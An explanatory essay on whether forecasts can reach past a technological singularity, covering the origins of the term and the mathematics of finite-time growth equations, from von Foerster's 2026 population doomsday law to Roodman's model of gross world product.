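# Can forecasts extend beyond a technological singularity?

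## What is a technological singularity, and what would it mean to forecast past one?

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes extreme, usually because machines, or people aided by machines, come to exceed human intelligence. Writers disagree about what would define it, whether it will happen and when. Many also claim that people living before it cannot know much about the world after it. This is a separate claim about the limits of human knowledge, which someone can accept or reject regardless of when they expect a singularity.

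### Where the term came from

The term "singularity", as applied to technology, comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. His account is a single sentence in his own words, and it doesn't mention machine intelligence. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving smoothly, and near an essential singularity the function doesn't approach any single value or infinity. Ulam does not explain whether he meant the term so strictly. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* also repeats an "alleged" definition by von Neumann, about progress becoming incomprehensibly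 rapid and complicated, but those words do not appear in Ulam's sentence.

Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism most later writers rely on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

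Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first use of the term in print to an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He set out the idea more fully a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. There, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and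 without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005, shifts the emphasis to growth curves. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each technological advance is used to produce the next, so the power of technology grows exponentially. He dates the Singularity to 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because its value goes towards infinity. The name fits Kurzweil's evidence badly, because an exponential curve has a finite value at every date and so never breaks down.

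### Three claims under one name

By the late 1990s, people used the word "singularity" in so many senses that the economist Robin Hanson tried to limit discussion to one, Vinge's. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited thirty-four people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. One commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote that "the singularity" stood for at least three separate claims: that technological progress will become so fast that its curve looks vertical (verticality), that minds much more capable than human ones will exist (superintelligence), and that people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards (unpredictability).

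Bostrom read Vinge as believing all three. He asked whether, if progress shot up and superintelligence arrived but the outcome turned out to be foreseeable, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. He considered this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other. In his reply, Vinge kept two of the claims, the second in a mild form. He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He described verticality as a plausible side effect.

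One of the claims can hold without the others. Verticality, for example, does not need Superintelligence. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reviews a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people produce more ideas and better technology feeds more people. In that model, population and technology become infinite at a definite date, with only ordinary human brains involved.

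Sandberg also gives the reverse case, which he takes from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below, overtaking humans without accelerating. The change might still feel abrupt, because people notice differences in intelligence near their own level far more readily than differences well below it. They would see a long stagnation and then a jump. Max More, another of Hanson's commentators, reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds. He expected a superintelligence to need money, cooperation and physical work from organisations much slower than itself, so he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".

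Unpredictability does not require Verticality or Superintelligence. The weather a few months from now is unpredictable in detail, and no superhuman mind is responsible. Bostrom was also "not at all sure" that Unpredictability would follow even if Verticality and Superintelligence were both true. He regretted that some people had included it in the definition of the singularity, because the claim is much stronger than it looks. If it were true, nothing could be known about the world after the singularity, and anyone who really believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity rather than a bad one.

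Later definitions have tended to separate the singularity itself from the question of whether we can see past it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives a singularity hypothesis three components: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will undergo accelerated growth, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. None of these concerns what we can know, so a singularity of this kind could in principle be entirely foreseeable. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and the first two disagree about forecasting. Accelerating Change, in its strong form, holds that technology follows smooth curves, which make prediction possible. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that prediction fails once minds smarter than ours are driving events. Someone who expects the singularity because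 the curves are smooth, and also thinks nothing can be known beyond it, needs to explain where the curves stop being smooth.

### An infinity, a horizon or a levelling-off

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Several describe what drives the change, such as self-improving technology or a shift to a new form of social organisation. For forecasting, the important distinction is between the meanings he labels infinite progress, prediction horizon and inflexion point, because they have very different implications for the period after a singularity.

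Infinite progress means that the rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity within a finite time. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think this plausible. The possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of a collapsing universe that reaches an infinite information state at its end, where, as Sandberg remarks, there is literally no "after" to forecast. Vinge rejected this meaning more than once. In his 1998 replies he called the suggestion of something going infinite probably the greatest weakness of the name "singularity". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that he had borrowed from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, similarly holds that when a prediction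 in a physical theory leads to division by zero, new laws or regularities will set in, though we can't learn what they are from the division by zero. Sandberg worries about critics who assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

A prediction horizon, by contrast, is a property of a forecaster. It is the distance into the future beyond which a person's or model's predictions are no better than uninformed guesses, and it can differ between forecasters looking at the same world.

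The idea of the singularity as an inflexion point assumes that growth follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Knowledge, for example, grows exponentially at first, then slows as the remaining discoveries become scarce, and finally approaches a ceiling. The singularity is the steep middle of the curve, which Sandberg describes as a historically very brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. If this is right, the level of technology should be easier to forecast long after the singularity than during it, because by then it hardly changes. But the forecast depends on knowing the ceiling, and data from the early part of an S-curve contain very little information about that.

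People confuse these meanings largely because exponential and hyperbolic growth look alike for a long time. In exponential growth each doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, because the growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. The table shows one quantity of each kind, both starting at 1 and taking ten years to double the first time.

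| Doublings completed | Size | Years elapsed if every doubling takes 10 years | Years elapsed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 200 | 19.99998 |

The third column goes on forever, and the quantity has a value in every year. The last column never gets past 20, because ten years plus five plus two and a half and so on add up to 20. Infinitely many doublings happen before year 20, and the pattern assigns no size to year 20 itself. This is a finite-time singularity. It arrives with rather little warning, because after 19 years the hyperbolic quantity is only 20 times its original size, and all the remaining growth happens in the final year. Kurzweil sometimes describes a second level of growth, in which the exponential rate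 itself rises exponentially. This is faster than anything in the third column, but it too stays finite at every date.

### What counts as a forecast

Forecasting past a singularity assumes that one could tell when it was over. Vinge's 2005 talk distinguishes a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which would take years and leave people who might dispute when it began and ended. In a soft takeoff, "after the singularity" has no clear starting point, so forecasters do better to name a calendar date or an observable condition.

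The answer also depends on how much one has to know for it to count as prediction. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also took part in Hanson's discussion, proposed a low standard. He argued that, apart from near-certainties such as tomorrow's sunrise, calling a future predictable means that its possibilities do not all deserve equal probability. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, a world after superhuman AI is predictable to some degree if there is good reason to think even one outcome is more likely than another.

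The criterion is a good answer to the claim that the future is "unknowable", because one well-founded inequality between probabilities is enough to refute that claim. One weakness is that equal probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "Humans survive or they do not" makes two cases, and a finer list of ways to survive makes many more, so spreading belief evenly over each list gives different probabilities of survival. The criterion also does not measure usefulness, since a forecaster who can justify odds of 51 to 49 meets it. Still, it makes predictability a matter of degree, so one can ask which sorts of statement keep some predictive value and how far into the future they keep it.

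A dated point forecast names an event or a value and a time. It is the easiest kind to check and generally the first to fail, because a modest error about the pace of change is enough to make it wrong. Good's expectation for the twentieth century was a forecast of this kind, and its failure was not caused by a singularity.

A trend forecast extends a pattern in past data. It can be right despite many errors of detail, but only while the process that produced the data continues. Vinge's 1993 prediction rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He was using a trend to forecast an event that, on his account, would make people discard their existing models. This is consistent, but it means he cannot use the trend to forecast what comes after the event.

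A bound is a forecast of what will not happen. Sandberg points out that if nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of the elapsed time, so any growth that depends on physical resources must eventually fall below an exponential. This should hold for any intelligence, as long as the physics is right. But the forecast is vague, because a great many different futures are consistent with the bound.

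Finally, a conditional forecast describes what follows if some event occurs, without predicting whether or when it will. Good's paper includes the conditional forecast that if an ultraintelligent machine exists, it can design better machines, as well as a date for the first one. The twentieth century ended without such a machine, which refuted the date but left the conditional untested. A conditional forecast can therefore extend far past a singularity, provided the reasoning from condition to consequence does not depend on rules that the singularity would change.

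How far ahead a system can be forecast can depend on what is being predicted. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount of time. Yet AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that in relatively simple chaotic systems, one can often reliably predict the statistics of the motion even when one can't predict the particular course of events.

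Years are not always the right measure of how far ahead a forecast looks. After reading Vinge's replies, Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and that they disagreed about timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to envision. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change would probably take only a few years once superhuman AI appeared. If so, forecasting 2040 could be as hard as forecasting the remote future, and would require the same methods.

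## What does a growth equation say after the date at which it goes to infinity?

If a growth equation becomes infinite in some year, we can still put later years into the formula for its solution. The result may be negative, imaginary or close to zero, depending on details of the equation that hardly affect its fit to the past. Several authors have therefore regularised their equations, which means altering them near the singular date to keep the values finite. A regularised equation gives a forecast for later years, but much of that forecast comes from the alteration rather than the data.

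### Where the singular date comes from

Let y be the quantity that grows, such as a population, and suppose that it changes at the rate

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a positive constant. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B, so B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. The economist David Roodman uses a version of this equation, with random shocks, for gross world product.

If B is zero, the growth rate is s at every size, and the solution is the exponential y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the size at time zero.

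If B is above zero, put everything involving y on one side, which gives y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B·s·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes. When it reaches zero, y is infinite. That happens at

t* = 1/(B·s·y₀^B) = 1/(B·g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at time zero. A population growing at 2 percent a year with B = 1 becomes infinite in 50 years. With B = 0.1 it takes 500 years, and with B = 0 it never happens. The current growth rate is fairly easy to measure, but B has to come from a long stretch of history, and halving the estimate of B doubles the wait.

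The quantity becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive B, however small. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent 1+B as (n+1)/n and started the quantity at 1. The solution is then (n/(n−t))^n, which is infinite at t = n. A larger n makes that date later, but only an exponent of exactly 1 removes it. With n = 100, the exponent is 1.01 and the formula becomes infinite at t = 100, while an ordinary exponential never does. At t = 5, the formula gives 169 and the exponential gives 148. Both have grown more than a hundredfold by then, and the 14 percent difference between them could easily be missed in historical data.

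Moravec also tried rules even closer to the boundary. If the growth rate is 1 + log x, the solution is always finite: exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential of the sort Kurzweil sometimes describes. Squaring that growth rate gives exp(t/(1−t)), which is infinite at t = 1.

After the singular date, these formulas give very different results. With B = 1, y is negative. With B = 2, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, so there is no real answer. With B = 1/2, y is positive but shrinks from infinity, which violates the original equation because that equation requires any positive quantity to grow. Exp(t/(1−t)) starts again just above zero and rises toward about 0.37.

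This variety arises because a differential equation determines a solution's value at each moment from its value just before. The solution has no finite value at the singular date, so the starting size doesn't determine the solution after it. For B = 1, a curve after that date can have its singularity at any date and still satisfy the equation. Choosing the curve given by the same formula as before is a matter of notation.

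### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known equation of this type goes to infinity at a date that has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted it to world population in *Doomsday*. Demographers often assumed that crowding slows growth because individuals compete for limited resources. *Doomsday* suggested that this might be false for a species that can communicate. People form coalitions, and in the limit humanity behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, so the growth rate could rise with population.

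They collected 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit by least squares. It was

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical deviation of about 7 percent from the data. In the notation above, B is about 1.01. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of the 13th was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit itself gave an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way.

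Rounding the exponent to 1 makes the law easy to check by hand. For 1960, it gives 179 billion divided by 66.87, or about 2.7 billion.

| Year | Population by the rounded law | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.7 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.5 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.7 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2027 | minus 1.4 trillion | about 8.3 billion in late 2026 |
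| 2100 | minus 2.4 billion | – |

The negative numbers come from rounding the exponent to 1. With the published exponent of 0.99, the formula for 2027 raises a negative number to a fractional power, so it has no real value.

World population was about 8.3 billion shortly before the date, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The 5.5-year uncertainty in the date, which extends into 2032, is too small to explain the law's error. Moving the singular date to the end of that range, with the rest of the formula unchanged, still gives more than 30 billion people in November 2026.

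For three decades, though, the law predicted population well. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in *Science* as "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the table supports that title for 1987. The 1960 article had caused a sensation in the press, as the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and he told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

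The law's error showed up in growth rates before it showed up in totals. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the peak of the growth rate at 1970, when it was 2.1 percent a year. They date the five-billion mark to 1987 and the six-billion mark to 1999, which implies growth of 1.5 percent a year, compared with the 3 percent the law predicted for that period. The law's total for 2000 was still within 10 percent of the actual population, because a total adds up centuries of growth and responds slowly to a change in the current rate.

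The three authors had thought they were extrapolating only a short way. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the date lay only 4 percent beyond the end of the data. The 4 percent is correct in years, but by their own law the population had doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 4 percent. The shrinking error measures how well the data fix the date if the law is right, and does not include the chance that people will start to behave differently.

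How far this counts as a failed prediction depends on what von Foerster and his coauthors were claiming. Their forecast was conditional, since the paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". *Time* reported that von Foerster did not believe population would become infinite and was using the idea to attract attention. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also considers the paper tongue-in-cheek. The closing pages of von Foerster's paper call for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by reducing the average family to a little over two children.

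In April 1962 the same three authors published a further article in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". To demographers, a projection works out what follows from stated assumptions, and is wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong. A forecast adds that the assumptions will hold. The doomsday date is still valid as a projection, but it failed as a forecast. Cohen told Gibbs that it failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a fair criticism of the equation, though less so of the original paper, which discusses smaller families at some length and treats them as something society would have to arrange. Birth rates have since fallen in many countries without any such arrangement.

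### Computers in place of people

Moravec had already applied the same mathematics to machines in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He let W be the world's knowledge and V be computing power, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If humans alone do the research, at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all of it, knowledge grows at the rate V, and the solution is V = −1/t. Here t starts out negative, and computing power becomes infinite when t reaches zero.

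In the version he considered most realistic, humans keep working while computers gradually overtake them. Knowledge then grows at the rate 1 + V, and

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Well before t = 0, computing power grows almost exactly exponentially because the human contribution dominates. The curve bends upwards around t = −1 and reaches infinity at t = 0. After that, the formula gives negative computing power, which rises from minus infinity towards −1. Knowledge is the logarithm of computing power, so it is no longer a real number.

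Moravec thought the assumption V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried a much weaker one, in which the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge and so does the number of computers. Total computing power is then W². With the human contribution included, dW/dt = W² + 1, and the solution is

W = tan(t)

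The solution, tan(t), starts at zero and reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57. It then reappears at minus infinity, climbs through zero at 3.14 and goes to infinity again at 4.71, repeating this cycle forever. Moravec noted that the solution "has lots of singularities" and that he liked the one at π/2.

Computing power, V, looks less obviously absurd when plotted alone. V is the square of the tangent, so it is never negative. It comes down from infinity after 1.57, falls to zero at 3.14 and then rises again. One could take this for a forecast of collapse and renewal, but the values between 1.57 and 3.14 come from squaring a negative stock of knowledge. A plausible value after the singularity is therefore no evidence that the model still applies there, and one has to check every variable.

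The singularity at π/2 also depends heavily on the assumption about knowledge. If V equals W instead of W², knowledge grows exponentially and there is no singular date. Moravec had no data to distinguish between these cases, and his equations show only which assumptions about research lead to an infinity.

### A singularity as the end of a regime

Johansen and Sornette treat singularities in history much as Hut treats infinities in physics. They write that singularities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". One of their examples is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised mathematics, it rotates infinitely many times in a finite period. A real coin speeds up in the same way until air drag and contact with the table stop it abruptly.

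Johansen and Sornette fitted accelerating growth to world population, estimates of world economic output and several stock indices, and got a singular date of 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before that date, a gap equal to 4 percent of the two thousand years they studied. They interpret the slowdown as the usual rounding-off of a singularity in a finite system, which suggests to them that humanity has already entered the transition.

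Part of this is hard to dispute. An equation with a singular date cannot describe a real population up to that date, so the pattern must end sooner. But the date is only an upper limit on how long the equation can hold. In 1970, the singular date was still a full lifetime away, and the acceleration was already over. A reading is also hard to test if continued acceleration and a slowdown 80 years early both count as support for it.

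The singular date is also uncertain. Johansen and Sornette report that a direct fit has many solutions whose errors differ by at most a few percent. They could capture the acceleration with the date fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050, and a simple power law with the date left free gave 2078. Adding oscillations that become more rapid as the date approaches gave 2056, with 2079 as a second solution. The range of 2052 ± 10 comes from repeating the fit on slightly different selections of the data, excluding one that stopped in 1970 and gave significantly different results.

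They also used their stock-market fit to forecast the Dow Jones index before the singularity, putting it at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, although they warned that extrapolation close to the singular date was unreliable. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it was still far below 100,000 in 2026.

The feedback that creates a singularity can be spread across several variables, a mathematical result that is useful whether or not one accepts the predicted dates. Suppose that technology A and capital K each help the other to grow, with A growing at the rate A^θ·K^β, and that output depends on both in the usual way. If capital is held constant, technology becomes infinite in finite time only if θ is above 1. If capital grows too, it is enough for θ + β to exceed 1, so someone who studied technology alone could miss the singularity.

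A growth equation can also have no real solution after a singularity even when the quantity itself stays finite there. Suppose p satisfies p = e^(t·p). As t rises from zero, p rises from 1 and reaches about 2.72 at t = 0.37, where its growth rate becomes infinite. Beyond that time, no real number satisfies the equation.

Johansen and Sornette say they "attempt to guess" what happens after 2052. Their guesses include a severe recession with the rich living behind fortifications, a balanced economy that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, which might start a new acceleration and lead to another singularity centuries later. None of these guesses follows from the equation, which would have the same singular date in every case.

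### Turning the infinity into a peak

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), does derive a definite future. Yakovenko plots 1/N, the inverse of population, against time. Hyperbolic growth appears on this plot as a falling straight line, and the population becomes infinite where the line reaches zero. From about 1800 to 2000, the data lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, the data curve above that line.

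His full equation for the years since 1700 includes a term for ordinary exponential growth. Apart from its constants, it is the same equation as Moravec's for humans and computers working together. Near the singular date it reduces to N = C/(2030 − t), with C = 2.63×10^11. To stop 1/N from reaching zero, Yakovenko replaces the time remaining, 2030 − t, with

√((2030 − t)² + τ²)

where τ is 32 years. Long before 2030 the extra term makes almost no difference. In 2030 itself the square root equals 32 instead of zero, so the population has a maximum of C/τ, which he puts at 8.23 billion. Afterwards it declines, to 5.82 billion by 2062.

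The decline comes from the square root, which has the same value 32 years after 2030 as 32 years before it, so the model's figure for 2062 is the same as its figure for 1998. It does not take into account births or deaths in the 2050s. Yakovenko explains the rounding of the curve by arguing that growth cannot accelerate past a certain limit. In his model the characteristic time of growth never falls below 64 years, which is comparable to a human life. But he obtained the 32 years by fitting the curve and noticed the resemblance to a lifespan afterwards. A limit on acceleration would also be compatible with a population that levels off instead of declining.

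Even his own equations give different long-run populations. The simple form above declines towards zero, while the fuller version, with the exponential term, settles at about 0.44 billion people. The two give similar populations around 2030.

In the United Nations' 2024 medium scenario, world population peaks in the mid-2080s, half a century later than Yakovenko predicts. He points out that the UN has been moving its projected peak earlier, and acknowledges that the actual peak could come a decade or two later than his own date. In February 2026 he was still presenting the work under the title *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*.

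The height of the peak is already in doubt. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's, and the last one he used, 8.062 billion for 2023, is still under his maximum of 8.23 billion. TechSpot's figure of about 8.3 billion for October 2026 is over it, but it isn't a World Bank count. If the World Bank's total has kept rising by about 70 million a year since 2023, it passed the maximum around the end of 2025. An excess of a percent or so would not refute a model that isn't meant to be very precise. The growth rate is a bigger problem, as it was for the doomsday equation. For 2026, the simple form implies growth of less than 0.4 percent, or about 30 million people, which is under half the recent annual increase.

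### Several futures from the same past

The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a different regularisation in 1996. He changed the formula for the number of people added each year instead of the formula for the population itself, so that the yearly increase peaks at the singular date and then declines towards zero. The population keeps rising towards a ceiling.

Both rules use the same constants here (C, 2030 and 32 years), so their results differ only because of the choice of rule. Kapitza used other constants, which makes the last column an illustration, not his forecast. All figures are in billions.

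| Year | No regularisation | Square root | Kapitza's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1900 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1950 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2000 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 2030 | infinite | 8.2 | 12.9 |
| 2062 | −8.2 | 5.8 | 19.4 |
| 2100 | −3.8 | 3.4 | 22.3 |

In 1950 the two regularised curves are less than 3 percent apart, well inside the 7 percent scatter of the data that Von Foerster and colleagues used. Both overestimate that year's population of about 2.5 billion by similar amounts. A demographer in 1950 could not have chosen between them, yet they differ by 19 billion people in 2100.

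Later data do help, because with these constants Kapitza's rule gives 11.1 billion for 2023, which is clearly wrong. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's proposal because the yearly increase had peaked by about 2000, so Kapitza's singular date had to be around then, whereas the straight line on the inverse plot gives 2030. This is a good objection, since none of the fits to long-run population puts the infinity as early as 2000. However, Yakovenko's regularisation helped determine the exact year 2030. He explains that 2040 and 2050 also fit the data up to 2000 decently, but that the square root can follow the later data only with the earlier date. That date is also the year of the peak in his model.

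Observations can therefore rule out a regularisation once growth has started to deviate from the original curve, but by then the original law has already failed, and many alternatives remain. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also matches the historical record reasonably well. Bystroff, in *Footprints to singularity*, fits another accelerating curve to the data up to 1970, attributes the slowdown since then to the limits of what the Earth can support, and predicts a peak within ten years. *Peak Population Projections* extends recent trends with two deliberately crude curves, which peak in 2042 and 2033.

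These forecasts differ mostly in the number of children people are assumed to have, and a series of population totals contains little information about that. Johansen and Sornette defend the use of totals by analogy with materials under stress, where the combined sound of all the small cracks predicts a break better than close study of each one. For population, the detail turned out to matter more, because growth stopped accelerating when birth rates fell. The UN works from births and deaths by age, so it can at least account for that fall as it happens. It still has to assume a future birth rate, and *Peak Population Projections* argues that the assumed rate already departs from current trends.

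## Can the history of economic growth show what follows the next acceleration?

World population growth stopped accelerating around 1970. Growth in gross world product (GWP), the total annual output of the world economy, has slowed less, and GWP reflects how much each person produces as well as how many people there are. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of GWP has taken since the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling took about 1,000 years. The next seven, ending in 1975, took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and the one after that took 20.

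The economists David Roodman and Robin Hanson have both tried to make forecasts from the history of economic growth. Roodman treats that history as one process in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, which leads to infinite output. Hanson divides it into a few long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate. He can therefore forecast how fast the economy would double after the next jump, without predicting infinite output.

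### A single process with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He posted the paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019. Informally, he adds two terms to the growth rate in von Foerster's doomsday equation:

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is GWP, and Roodman calls B the scale effect. The constant δ represents a very slow decay, as when a society loses knowledge.

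The shocks are Roodman's main addition. Earlier authors mostly drew a smooth curve through the data and treated each point's distance from it as error. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth, so a plague or a lucky invention can hasten or delay later growth by centuries. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account of the same work, shows twenty simulated histories that start from the estimated GWP of 10,000 BCE, about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. One goes to infinity by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by the year 5000. In a set of 10,000 simulations, actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

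Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46 percent and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. With GWP starting at its 2019 level, the median predicted date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The estimated probability that no explosion ever comes is about 10^−69.

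Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but the decay term can overcome the feedback only in a very small economy. By 2019 the world economy was so large that only an extremely long run of bad shocks could shrink it enough for decay to take over. The 10^−69 probability assumes that the model is correct, and Roodman notes that his simulations leave out uncertainty about its structure. Even a one-in-a-million chance that growth stops following the equation would be 10^63 times larger than the probability he calculated.

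The model needs a rule for what happens when a simulated path reaches infinity. Mathematically, the path can either stay there or bounce straight back to finite values, and Roodman tried both. The version in which paths stay fitted the data better, so his simulations contain no economic history after an explosion.

### Where the fit fails

Roodman refitted the model for each date, using only earlier data, to find out which events it could have anticipated. Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from data up to 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data by then included the start of the industrial revolution. All four values since 1990 are low relative to the model's predictions. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered randomly over time, so Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century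 growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

Recent growth has fallen further short of the equation than the good overall fit suggests. In the smooth version of the equation, the time left until GWP becomes infinite is 1/(B × growth rate). With B at 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019, the economy should have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year. GWP actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. The smooth curve then rises by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, whereas growth of around 3 percent a year, which is closer to what happened, would raise GWP by less than a quarter. As with the doomsday equation, the curve still seemed to match the level of the data after it had stopped matching the growth rate.

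The predicted date has also moved later as data were added. With data up to 2000, Roodman gets a median explosion year of 2031. With data up to 2019, he gets 2047, so the wait shortened by only three years over those nineteen. When he uses DeLong's GWP estimates instead of his own, the data up to 2000 give 2022, which has passed.

Roodman's case for taking the model seriously anyway rests on economic theory. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives the example of an economy that produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Suppose that people reinvest enough in one generation to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, four times as much reinvestment adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6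 × 6, or 36. After another generation, output is 1,764.

Growth speeds up here because everyone can use the same idea at once, so better technology multiplies everything else. The standard model of steady growth, developed by the economist Robert Solow in the 1950s, avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is. Roodman finds no equally natural explanation for why growth per person in the leading economies has been nearly constant for two centuries. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, so steady population growth does not seem to explain it.

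This is a good reason not to assume that steady growth will last forever, but a weaker reason to expect it to end soon. Two centuries of steady growth are evidence that it will continue, even if no one can explain why it has lasted.

### What Roodman thinks the equation leaves out

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. Like Johansen and Sornette, he takes the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies, and he suggests three factors it neglects that might start to matter.

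One is how long things take. The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly. This may be close enough when growth is 1 percent a year, but perhaps not when it is 1 percent an hour. Real economies move in finite steps, like the generations in the example above, where output eventually becomes huge but never infinite. Roodman thinks this correction only means that GWP would get "stupendously big" instead of infinite. How big, and how fast, would depend on how long it takes to build things and spread ideas at full speed, and a record of slow growth offers little evidence about that.

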